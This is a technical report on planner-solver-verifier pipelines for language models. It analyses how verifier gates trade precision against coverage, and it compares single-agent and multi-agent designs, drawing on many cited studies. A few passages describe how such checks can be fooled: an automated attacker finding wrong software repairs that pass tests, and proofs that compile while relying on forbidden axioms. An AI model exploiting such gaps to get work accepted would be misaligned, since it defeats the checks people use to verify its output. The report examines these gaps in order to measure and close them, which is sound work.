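# Planner-solver-verifier pipelines for language models, and how accept-or-retry checks affect their reliability

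## The pipeline, its four roles and the gate

A planner-solver-verifier pipeline applies a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) to problems that take several steps. It makes a fixed sequence of calls, each of which has one role and passes its output to the next. A plain system instead sends the model the whole problem once and returns the reply. The **planner** breaks the problem into steps without solving it. The **hypothesis stage** proposes a candidate approach or answer to work out and test. The **solver** carries out the plan and produces an answer, and the **verifier** judges that answer. One model can fill all four roles under different instructions, or each role can have its own model. The verifier can also be a proof checker or a program that runs tests, rather than a language model.

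Many of these systems put a **gate** after the verifier. If the verifier's confidence reaches a threshold t, the gate releases the answer; otherwise, it sends the problem back for another attempt. The gate is meant to stop wrong answers, but it relies only on the verifier's judgment, which can be mistaken, so it also rejects some right answers and releases some wrong ones. Whether the pipeline is more reliable than its solver alone depends on how often each error happens and on how the second attempt changes the rejected answers.

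### One problem from start to finish

A school arithmetic problem can illustrate the parts of the pipeline. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 such problems that researchers still use to test these systems. In one problem, Beth bakes "4, 2 dozen batches" of cookies in a week and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The quoted phrase could mean four batches of two dozen each, or four batches that make two dozen altogether. The intended answer is 6, which follows from the first reading.

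| Stage | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The problem | Step 1: find the total number of cookies. Step 2: divide it by 16. |
| Hypothesis stage | The problem and the plan | Each batch holds two dozen, so the total should be 4 × 24 and each share a whole number. |
| Solver | The problem, the plan and the hypothesis | 4 × 24 = 96; 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Answer: 6. |
| Verifier | The problem and the solver's work | Confidence 0.93, no objections |
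| Gate, with t = 0.80 | The confidence | Accept |

The confidence and the threshold are made up for the example. If the solver had assumed two dozen cookies in all, it would have returned 24 ÷ 16 = 1.5. A competent verifier would return a low score for that answer, say 0.35, with the objection that the solution misreads the batches. The gate would then send the problem back.

Prompts for the planner and solver can be very short. In *SAGE* (2026), the planner gets the question and must return a numbered plan that a solver can follow. The solver then gets the question and the plan. *BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024), a framework for automating industrial tasks, also has the planner state which tasks depend on which, so ordinary code can release each task once its inputs are ready.

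The hypothesis stage is the least standard of the four. In *Reasoning With a Star*, Lee, Spiewak and Walsh (2025) tested one design that states a hypothesis before solving and another that goes straight from plan to answer to critique. *VeriEvol* (2026) checks answers to picture-based mathematics problems before they enter a dataset. Several solvers answer independently, and the system treats each first answer as a hypothesis that later calls try to refute.

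Verifiers differ in what they receive and in what they return. Crawford and colleagues give their verifier the original instruction and the final result, and it returns true or false. They withhold the plan and the intermediate work to avoid biasing it. The verifier in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) checks each subtask against a written requirement and returns 1 or 0. *Meta-Agent* (2026) specifies a mathematics verifier that receives much more, including the solver's steps, strategy and stated confidence, and returns pass, fail or "needs revision" with a list of errors. A designer can usefully adjust the gate's threshold t only if the verifier returns a graded score, because when the score is always 0 or 1, every t between the two gives the same decisions.

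### The control flow

Written out, the whole procedure with one retry looks like this:

```
input: problem x, threshold t, fallback rule F

1.  plan = planner(x)
2.  notes = empty
3.  for attempt = 1, 2:
4.      h = hypothesis(x, plan, notes)
5.      y[attempt] = solver(x, plan, h, notes)
6.      s[attempt], objections = verifier(x, y[attempt])
7.      if s[attempt] >= t: return y[attempt]
8.      notes = y[attempt] and objections
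9.  return F(y[1], y[2], s[1], s[2])
```

Line 3 sets the **bounded retry**, a fixed limit on further attempts after a rejection. Here the limit is one. Line 7 is the gate. Line 9 is the **fallback rule**, which determines what the system does when no retries are left. It can return the last answer, return the best-scored answer, or abstain.

The fallback rule can determine whether the pipeline returns the right answer. Suppose the solver correctly answers 6 to the cookie problem on its first try, but the verifier scores the answer only 0.72, so the gate rejects it. The retry produces 1.5, which scores 0.40. Returning the last answer gives 1.5, returning the best-scored answer gives 6, and abstaining gives no answer. If the rule is to return the last answer, the second score cannot change which answer the pipeline returns, so the second verifier call only labels that answer as passed or failed.

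The loop doesn't need a language model to decide what happens next. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the machinery around the model that controls what the model sees, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when it may stop. *VReAct* (2026) describes a system that keeps all of this in ordinary code, with named constants that limit the steps and retries. The system first runs the checks that need little compute, and uses a model to judge only where those checks are inconclusive.

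*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a fuller version of the same loop. Its solver, called the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports the answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover may defend its answer or change it. If the verifier reaches its turn limit without a verdict, the attempt counts as rejected. Each new attempt starts with a short summary of the failed ones, and if the attempts run out, the system takes a majority vote among their final answers. An answer that the prover changed after a challenge does not count as high-confidence, even if the verifier later accepts it, because the change is a sign that the prover was unsure to begin with.

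### Merged, missing and renamed roles

Few published systems have exactly these four roles in this order. For mathematics, *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver and a verifier with no planner, and the verifier either approves the solution or triggers another round. The pair is run both on one shared set of model weights and on two separate sets, so "two agents" can mean one model or two. Crawford and colleagues keep the planner but send rejected results back to it, so a retry produces a new plan as well as a new solution.

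In *The Trace Is the State* (2026), the verifier checks the candidate solution and then writes the final answer itself. This removes the accept-or-reject gate, and a mistaken verifier can directly overwrite a correct answer. The specification in *Meta-Agent* partly removes the gate, since its verifier returns a "verified answer" that may differ from the solver's.

Papers also use the word "gate" differently. In *VReAct*, a "gate" is a deterministic check in code, such as whether a plan lists the same subtask twice, and a "judge" is a call to a model. In *VeriEvol*, the gate is a deterministic rule that combines several conditions, including the answer's format, the verifier's approval and agreement among the solvers. Two papers that both report that a gate helped may therefore have tested quite different mechanisms. In this report, "gate" always means the rule that turns the verifier's judgment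 into a decision to accept or retry.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

In this example, a solver attempts 1,000 problems and gets 70 percent of them right on the first attempt (the **solver accuracy**, p = 0.70). The gate accepts 90 percent of the correct answers (the **true-accept rate**, a = 0.90) and 30 percent of the wrong ones (the **false-accept rate**, f = 0.30). The first pass through the gate gives the following results.

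| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

While the system runs, only the columns are visible. Identifying the rows requires an answer key, so a and f have to be measured on problems with known answers. "Correct" in such tests usually means that the final answer matches the key. A faulty derivation that happens to reach 6 therefore belongs in the top row, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions in their training data reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

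In the table, 70 of the rejected answers are correct, which is a quarter of all rejections. Some were rejected because the verifier misjudged the mathematics, and others because of rules that have little to do with mathematics. For example, the verifier in *Meta-Agent* must return "needs revision" for a fraction typed as plain text, so a correct answer in the wrong format goes back to the solver along with the wrong ones.

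Two more rates describe how retries change the 280 rejected answers. The **repair rate** r is the chance that a retry turns one of the 210 rejected wrong answers into a correct one. The **damage rate** d is the chance that a retry turns one of the 70 rejected correct answers into a wrong one. If the system always returns the retry's answer, it can gain at most 210 correct answers and lose at most 70.

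### Accuracy, precision and coverage

Suppose first that there is no retry and the system abstains whenever the gate rejects. **Precision** is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 630 of 720, or 87.5 percent. **Coverage** is the share of problems on which the system gives an answer, here 72 percent. In symbols:

- coverage = pa + (1 − p)f
- precision = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

End-to-end accuracy is the share of all problems that the system answers correctly. With abstention, it equals precision times coverage, which is pa, or 63 percent, compared with 70 percent for the solver alone. The gate has therefore made the returned answers much more trustworthy, but the system gets fewer problems right. Under a fallback rule that always returns an answer, coverage is 100 percent, and accuracy depends on the retry.

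Which number matters depends on how bad an error is compared with a blank answer. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a system that answers 90 percent of questions accurately but cannot identify its errors is "far less useful" in deployment than one that answers 60 percent with near-certainty and abstains on the rest. That is plausible if someone else can handle the remaining 40 percent, but it is false in an examination, where a blank scores nothing.

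Sedoc and colleagues' own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show that pairs of models with similar accuracy can differ widely in precision and coverage. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the answers accepted without revision had a precision of 84.2 percent at 77 percent coverage. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, precision was 97.6 percent at 43 percent coverage. The remaining answers were less accurate than the accepted ones, by about 30 percentage points for the Claude pair and 35 for the GPT pair. These figures imply that both pairs would have been right on roughly 77 or 78 percent of the questions had they answered every one, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

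Precision also depends on how often the solver is right. If a and f stay the same but the problems are harder, so that the solver is right only 30 percent of the time, the gate accepts 270 correct answers and 210 wrong ones, and precision falls to 56 percent. In practice, a and f would probably change too. Precision measured on easy problems is therefore a poor estimate of precision on hard ones.

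Accuracy has a different weakness, in that it can fail to measure the gate's effect at all. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports a comparison of six controllers, which are rules for what to do with a proposed answer. All six gained on the same GSM8K problem and no others, but the gate had almost never fired. On that problem, the model service gave different answers to identical requests, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable, and this was enough to produce the gain. A gate that rejects nothing leaves the solver's answers unchanged, so a comparison of accuracies means little without the number of rejections.

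### Where the design came from

The verifier was developed first. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct, had a second model write 100 solutions to each problem, and returned the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They set no threshold for the score, so the system returned a solution even when all 100 were bad.

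Planning began as a change to the prompt's wording. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3 to devise a plan and then carry it out in one call. Average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4 to 72.9 percent, and to 76.7 percent with more detailed instructions.

The loop had appeared two months earlier, in March 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write, criticize and rewrite its own output for up to four rounds. Results improved a good deal on most tasks but hardly changed on mathematics, because the model mostly failed to find its errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then found that self-correction lowered GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5 percent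 when the model stopped as soon as its answer matched the answer key.

Later systems divide the work more finely. In *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Reasoner both plans and solves, and a Verifier can accept a step, challenge it, go back to an earlier step or propose a new plan. A third role, the Meta-Strategist, keeps a record of failed attempts and decides on changes of plan, while a Python program controls the sequence. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia, a system for research mathematics with a generator, a verifier and a reviser, solved 6 of 10 unpublished research problems in one test.

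## What planning and hypothesis stages add, and what handoffs lose

A plan has three parts: a list of subtasks, a record of which subtasks need the results of others, and a condition that marks each subtask as complete. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, in which results flow only from earlier subtasks to later ones. For the cookie problem, in which 16 people share "4, 2 dozen batches", a planner might write:

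| Subtask | Needs | Returns | Complete when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Find the number of cookies | The description of the batches | total | total is a multiple of 12 |
| B. Share them among 16 people | total | share | 16 × share = total |

The wrong reading of the problem satisfies both conditions. If A returns 24 instead of 96, it passes because 24 is a multiple of 12. B then returns 1.5 and passes because 16 × 1.5 = 24. If the planner also requires each share to be a whole number, B fails its check, even though the error is in A. The system then retries B with the same 24, but dividing 24 by 16 correctly can't give 6, so only retrying A can fix the answer.

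A mistake in the plan is even harder to repair. If the planner writes "four batches make two dozen cookies", a solver that follows the instruction returns 24, and a verifier that compares the work with the plan approves it. This is a good reason to withhold the plan from the final verifier, as Crawford and colleagues do.

### Checks written by the planner

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* describes VeriMAP, a system in which a strong model acts as the planner. It produces a graph of subtasks, a named output for each one, and a set of checks that define when the subtasks are complete. Some checks are short Python programs that test an output's type, format or value. Others are plain-language instructions that a model applies. A cheaper model then solves each subtask. It receives the subtask's instruction and the outputs the subtask depends on, but not the original problem,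 so it cannot detect whether the planner misread the question.

A subtask passes only if it passes all its checks. If a check fails, the next attempt receives the Python error or the model's explanation. After three failed attempts, the planner gets a record of what happened and writes a new plan, and work starts over. The system allows up to five such rounds. Replanning could still solve the cookie problem because it can replace subtask A as well as B.

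The experiments used GPT-4.1 as planner and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as solver. The table below shows the percentage correct on each benchmark, and a model listed as "alone" had the same tools but no planner. Olympiads is a set of competition mathematics problems, BigCodeBench-Hard is a programming test, and MultiHopRAG consists of questions that require facts from several documents.

| System | GSM8K | Olympiads | BigCodeBench-Hard | MultiHopRAG |
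|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 90.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 91.8 | 40.8 | 36.5 | 68.4 |
| Plan without checks | 57.2 | 21.4 | 28.4 | 67.0 |
| Plan with a general verifier | 87.0 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 77.6 |
| VeriMAP | 93.6 | 41.2 | 40.5 | 78.2 |

The GSM8K column shows that planning can greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-4o-mini solves 90.0 percent of these school problems alone, but only 57.2 percent when a stronger model plans for it and the steps aren't checked. Much of the benefit of checking on GSM8K therefore comes from undoing the harm done by planning. VeriMAP beats GPT-4.1 alone by 9.8 points on MultiHopRAG, about 4 on programming, 1.8 on GSM8K and only 0.4 on Olympiads. The gain on Olympiads is much larger when the planner is o3, a model trained for reasoning. VeriMAP then scores 68.4 percent, against 58.6 percent for o3 alone.

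Replanning accounts for a good part of these results. When VeriMAP could use only its first plan, it scored 32.0 percent on Olympiads and 31.1 percent on BigCodeBench-Hard, about nine points lower on each than with replanning. Replanning did not improve results with the general verifier on BigCodeBench-Hard, probably because a failed test gives the planner more information than a general criticism does.

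Planner-written checks can also lower accuracy. On MultiHopRAG, Claude Sonnet 4 alone scored 84.4 percent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, accuracy was 74.2 percent without checks and 64.6 percent with VeriMAP's checks. The paper suggests that writing a good plan can be harder than answering the question when a model already does well. That may explain why the planned system without checks did worse than the model alone, but not why adding checks lowered accuracy further. Nearly all the checks on this dataset are in ordinary language, so a likely cause is that the cheaper model applying them rejected good results.

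Requiring every check to pass adds to this risk. If a correct result passes each check 98 percent of the time and the checks err independently, it passes all of them 90 percent of the time with five checks and 82 percent with ten. Each extra check lowers the gate's false-accept rate f, but also its true-accept rate a.

### Hypotheses and attempts to refute them

A plan commits the later stages to one way of dividing the problem. A hypothesis stage commits them to less, because they can still reject what it proposes. HTV-Agent, the part of *VeriEvol* that checks answers to picture-based problems, works in four steps:

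1. Two solvers answer the problem separately. One runs at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more predictable, and the other at a higher one, to encourage a different line of reasoning. A third solver runs only if they disagree. Each returns an answer, its reasoning, the evidence it relied on and a confidence.
2. A verifier looks for evidence against each answer. For multiple-choice questions, it tries to eliminate options without being told which one the solver chose. For numerical questions, it puts the answer back into the problem and looks for a contradiction. Separate tools test the arithmetic in Python and check that the quantities really appear in the picture.
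3. A decider, which is another model call, judges whether the objections are sound. It changes the answer if the refutation has good evidence, keeps the answer if the objection is unsupported, and rejects the problem if neither side is reliable.
4. The gate applies its fixed conditions, and a single failure is enough to reject.

The decider can keep a correct answer despite a mistaken objection, which the simple accept-or-retry loop cannot do. HTV-Agent's gate is still very strict. This suits screening training data, because a dataset builder can replace a good problem that gets rejected, but a user who asked a question still needs an answer.

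*VeriEvol* also tests HTV-Agent as a way to answer questions directly, using Gemini 3.5 Flash on 300 problems from each of six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 80.9 percent with a single call to 85.4 percent with HTV-Agent, and accuracy didn't fall on any benchmark. On MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, voting among the solvers added 6.0 points, and running code added only 0.8 more. On OlympiadBench, where problems need more computation, running code added 4.2 points on top of voting. None of the versions asked the verifier to confirm answers instead of refuting them, so the test didn't measure whether the instruction to refute matters.

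Using several solvers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three solvers are each wrong 5.5 percent of the time and err independently, their majority vote is wrong 0.9 percent of the time. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a simple form of shared failure, in which all solvers return the same result with probability ρ and otherwise answer independently. As the number of solvers grows, the error rate of the majority vote approaches ρ times the error rate of one solver. With ρ = 0.12, the majority vote of the same three solvers is wrong 1.4 percent of the time, and adding more solvers cannot bring this below 0.7 percent.

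### The case for a single agent

HTV-Agent made several calls where its comparison system made one, so its gain might come from the extra computation rather than the division of roles. Some sceptics make the same argument about multi-agent systems in general, which divide work among several model calls, starting from what happens at a handoff.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, put it in terms of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that one agent passes to the next. Since the first agent writes M from C, M cannot contain information about Y that C lacks:

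- I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The lowest error rate achievable from C is also no higher than the lowest achievable from M, because anyone who holds C could write the message M and then do whatever its recipient would have done.

Tran and Kiela then compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, giving both the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model produces while reasoning. One multi-agent design closely resembles a planner and solver. A planner splits the question into ordered steps, workers solve them in turn, and a final call combines the results. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, this design averaged 37.9 percent across four models and two datasets, against 41.8 percent for a single agent. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 38.7 and 42.6 percent,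 the same 3.9-point gap.

The other designs suggest that splitting the task lowers the score. At 10,000 tokens, a design that solves subtasks in parallel scored 39.9 percent. Debate, independent answers with a judge, and a set of specialists that each receive the whole question scored between 42.0 and 42.3 percent, almost level with the single agent.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the planner-and-workers design did not. In 23 of them, the correct answer appeared in the workers' reasoning but was missing from the final response. More often, the workers drifted away from the question and never found the answer. Dividing the work helped on 72 other questions, where the workers explored more possibilities than the single agent had.

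Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result. They model a system as a network of decision makers that share some evidence and pass messages. Unless new evidence enters, the network cannot outperform one ideal decision maker who sees all the shared evidence. A tool's output or a database lookup counts as new evidence, but a second model's opinion on the same text does not.

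A small experiment by Ao and colleagues illustrates how information lost in a handoff can limit a verifier. A planner assigned service providers to appointments using only short reports about which providers were available, and it got five of eight cases right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five, because the planner had already made the best decisions the reports allowed. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight, with an average of 2.25 extra lookups per case.

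The experiment had just eight cases and was set up so that missing information was the only obstacle. Language models also make errors when they have all the information they need, and a second look can catch those errors. The theorem compares a network with an ideal reasoner. Real solvers fall short of that ideal, so the theorem does not show whether a real single agent beats a real team.

### When division wins

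The most doubtful assumption is that a single agent makes full use of everything it has seen. Tran and Kiela call this "perfect context utilization", and they tested what happens without it by damaging the model's input. The single agent stayed ahead of the planner-and-workers design when 30 percent of the tokens were masked or replaced with random ones, but fell behind at 70 percent. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the highest level of damage.

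Real contexts are rarely damaged like this, but they do grow long, and models tend to make more mistakes in longer contexts. Anchan and Sen model the tradeoff between these mistakes and the harm from a handoff. In their model, a task is a chain of L steps that must all succeed. A single agent carries its whole history, so its context at step t holds c₀ + kt tokens, where c₀ is the length of the task statement and k is the number of tokens added per step. Its chance of error on a step, ε(c), rises with context length c. A divided system gives each agent a fresh context containing the task statement and an s-token summary from the previous agent.

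The model converts each error rate into a loss, g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)), so that the losses of successive steps add up. For small error rates the two are nearly equal, and a loss of 0.02 means about a 2 percent chance of failure. Each handoff adds a loss h, for the information that the summary leaves out. If every agent handles one step, division wins when:

- Σ [g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)] > (L − 1)h, summed over steps t = 2 to L

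The left side is the single agent's extra loss from its long context. The right side is the total loss from handoffs. If context length has no effect on errors, the left side is never positive and the single agent always does at least as well, as the sceptics conclude. If errors rise with context length and the extra loss per step eventually exceeds h, there is a crossover depth beyond which dividing the work is always better.

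Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. They assume g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and h = 0.02. A fresh agent then errs on about 1 percent of steps, while a single agent errs on 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the 100th. When g is a straight line with slope λ, the condition simplifies to:

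- L > 2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5

Dividing the work gives better overall results from 22 transactions onward. From the 12th transaction, the long context already hurts performance more per step than a handoff would, but the divided system needs another ten transactions to make up for its earlier handoffs, which did more harm than they prevented.

Handing off after every transaction is also wasteful. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h / λk), or about 4.5 here. Under the model, a single agent has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting all 100 transactions right. Using one agent per transaction raises this to 5 percent, and using one per five transactions raises it to 16 percent. An architecture can therefore be far more reliable than a single agent and still usually fail. Anchan and Sen extend the model with a verifier and one retry at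 each handoff. These help only if they prevent more errors than the solver could have prevented with the same tokens.

### The ledger experiment

These numbers were illustrative, so Anchan and Sen also measured the quantities on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The single agent worked through the ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a summary for the next. Some transactions give only the identifier of an amount from 3 to 12 steps earlier, so an agent must either remember the amount or find it in the summary.

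The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7 percent when its context was below 2,000 tokens to 71 percent above 36,000. To measure how much a handoff hurts accuracy, Anchan and Sen ran the same five transactions twice, once from the full history and once from a note. They used these measurements to predict a crossover at 10 transactions, then tested their predictions on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. The table gives the percentage of ledgers that each system processed without errors. It leaves out percentage fees because they depend on the running balance and so repeat earlier mistakes.

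| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 50 | 61 | 69 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |

The divided system did better at all three lengths, and it also got the final balance exactly right more often (64 against 49 percent at 20 transactions, and 10 against 0 percent at 100). The prediction for the divided system is the more impressive, since it used none of that system's results. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the prediction is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

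The experiment also gives only a rough estimate of the crossover. The predicted value has an uncertainty range of 6 to 27 transactions, and the shortest ledger had 20, so no test showed the single agent winning. A model that handles long contexts better than gpt-oss-20b should have a later crossover.

The handoffs in this experiment were unusually safe. The instructions required each note to include the balance, all open holds, and the identifier and amount of each of the last twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back further than twelve steps. A note that followed the instructions therefore contained everything the next agent could need. The measured loss per handoff was small (0.036), and its uncertainty range included zero. A planner that doesn't know which facts will matter later cannot write such precise instructions, so its handoffs will probably lose more.

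How well a model seems to cope with long contexts also depends on what the check counts as an error. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers rose only from 5.5 to 6.0 percent, but the share of replies without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5 percent. Of the 51 replies without that line, 47 gave the correct number, but a gate that checks the format strictly would reject all 51.

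### Results that favour many agents

Two opposing results seem to contradict the sceptics, and Anchan and Sen explain why neither does. In *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Tang, Liang and colleagues prove that the relative advantage of a multi-agent system grows without limit as a task gets longer. In their model, N agents attempt every step independently, and a selector picks the correct answer with probability r if at least one agent has found it. If one agent succeeds on a step with probability σ, the probabilities of completing d steps are:

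- single agent: σᵈ
- N agents: [r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ

With σ = 0.9, N = 3 and r = 0.98, a single agent completes 20 steps 12 percent of the time and the team 65 percent. The mathematics is correct, but it gives the team three times as many calls and treats its members' failures as independent. The result reflects the benefit of repeated attempts more than that of dividing the work, since the model includes no handoffs and long contexts have no effect. If both systems had the same compute budget, the outcome would depend on how often the agents fail together and how much a single agent gains from thinking longer.

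The other result is a working system. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues completed a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs under fixed rules. They divided the task into its million or so individual moves and gave each one to fresh agents, which voted until one answer led by a set margin. No single agent comes close to completing the whole task alone.

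According to Anchan and Sen, the method works because the handoffs lose almost no information. Each step receives the complete position of the disks, not a summary. Over a million steps, even a 0.00001 chance of losing necessary information at each handoff would reduce the chance of success to about 1 in 22,000, however good the voting was. Few tasks have a state that can be fully described in a short message.

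The disagreement about dividing a task therefore rests on the sceptics' assumption that an agent reasons equally well however much it has read. Meyerson and colleagues worked on a task so long that no existing model comes close to that ideal, and they could pass on the task's state without loss.

### An audit of automated designs

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports both outcomes. It tested six frameworks that automatically design a multi-agent system by choosing the roles, the order of calls or both. The baseline was self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question five times and the majority answer is used. The tests used four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on graduate-level science questions, very hard mathematics, software repair and web research.

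Self-consistency beat the automated designs almost everywhere, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The clear exception was very hard mathematics, where some frameworks improved GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The frameworks also didn't bring weaker models up to the level of stronger ones. GPT-5 with self-consistency reliably beat the most elaborate systems built on GPT-4o while using less than half the tokens.

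Jwalapuram and colleagues then looked at what the frameworks had actually built, and found that much of the structure did nothing:

- In one framework, DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately in about 70 percent of cases with GPT-4o and more than 90 percent with GPT-5. Giving them all the same general role worked slightly better than making them specialists (54.4 against 53.4 percent).
- Another, AFlow, searches for good designs. Half of its 14 final designs ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency under another name. Four of those seven scored below the ordinary version.
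- In MAS-Zero, a verifier chooses among candidate answers. With GPT-4o it picked the first one listed more than 45 percent of the time. Candidates from the later rounds of search, which cost just as much to produce, made up less than 15 percent of its choices.

The benchmarks might have been unsuited to dividing the work, so Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task that should favour it. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The system must work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and who did so first or last. The work for different investors is independent, and each part needs only a small piece of the long price tables.

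The automated frameworks still gained little. Only three results were significantly better than self-consistency, by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points, and they cost 1.9 to 5 times as much. A system the researchers designed by hand raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 percent at a similar cost. In that system, one model call turns the problem into a structured plan. For each investor, a second call extracts the relevant prices and a third does the calculations. Ordinary code runs the sequence and compares the investors at the end.

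This fits Anchan and Sen's model well, since each call has a short context and the handoffs contain exactly the numbers required. But the designers knew the form of every problem in advance, and they used code for the final comparison, which avoids arithmetic errors. The gain of 39.5 points therefore reflects expert knowledge and reliable code as well as shorter contexts. A general planner has to work out how to divide each problem, and the automated frameworks often fail at this.

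Even the expert design needed a capable solver. It raised the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 26.1 to 36.1 percent, but GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6 percent, because GPT-4o still made retrieval and calculation errors on the small pieces.

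## How well verifiers tell right answers from wrong ones

A gate's reliability depends on how often its verifier accepts correct answers (the true-accept rate, a) and wrong ones (the false-accept rate, f). The odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the solver's odds multiplied by a/f. In the earlier example of 1,000 problems, the solver is right 70 percent of the time, giving odds of 7 to 3. With a = 0.90 and f = 0.30, acceptance triples the odds to 7 to 1, a precision of 87.5 percent. If a and f were equal, acceptance would not change the odds.

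Both rates depend largely on what evidence the verifier uses.

| Verifier | Evidence | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | The answer's type, units or range | Any wrong answer in the right form |
| Program execution | The results of running tests | Failures on inputs that the tests leave out |
| Proof checker | A formal proof of a formal statement | A formal statement that misrepresents the problem |
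| Language model that reads the solution | The text of the problem and solution | Mistakes that the model would make itself |
| Language model that runs its own tests | The text and the results of those tests | Requirements the model overlooks, and tests that repeat the solver's mistake |

### Rules, tests and proofs

In the cookie problem, a rule that each share must be a whole number rejects 1.5 but accepts 7. Most published measurements of rules concern a stronger kind, which compares the answer with an answer key. A pipeline has no key for a new problem, but the measurements show how often even simple matching fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly from systems that use a verifier's judgments to train a model. It finds that when matching rules make errors, they usually reject correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99 percent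 of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86 to 93 percent of the correct answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35 to 58 percent of the correct answers.

Most of these mistakes concern notation. One audit tested four configurations of widely used checkers on answers written differently from the answer key but mathematically identical to it. The configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these answers. The audit also found a rule that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger.

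Program tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of programming problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger test suite rejected. Only about half of those accepted programs were wrong, so the larger suite had also rejected some correct ones. For 28.5 percent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests. That figure counts tasks with a gap in their tests. An ordinary solver would not find every gap, so f would normally be lower.

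A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a strict version of this check. The check confirms that the theorem matches a trusted statement, permits only approved axioms, and runs Lean's kernel, the small core program that validates proofs. The axiom rule is needed because a proof can compile while relying on a forbidden assumption.

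When the formal statement is trusted, f is close to zero. But most problems are written in ordinary language, and a person or a model has to translate them. If the translation mistakenly puts the total for the four batches at 24 cookies, Lean will accept a proof that each person gets 1.5. The olympiad system therefore uses a separate language model to check the work against the original problem. For physics problems, this reviewer rejects formal statements that omit a law, leave out a value from a figure or assume the answer.

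Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5 percent are correct (its precision). Since Lean checks the proofs, most of the wrong answers the system accepts presumably result from translation errors. A rejection is weak evidence of a mistake, because the system also rejects correct answers it can't prove.

### Language models that read the solution

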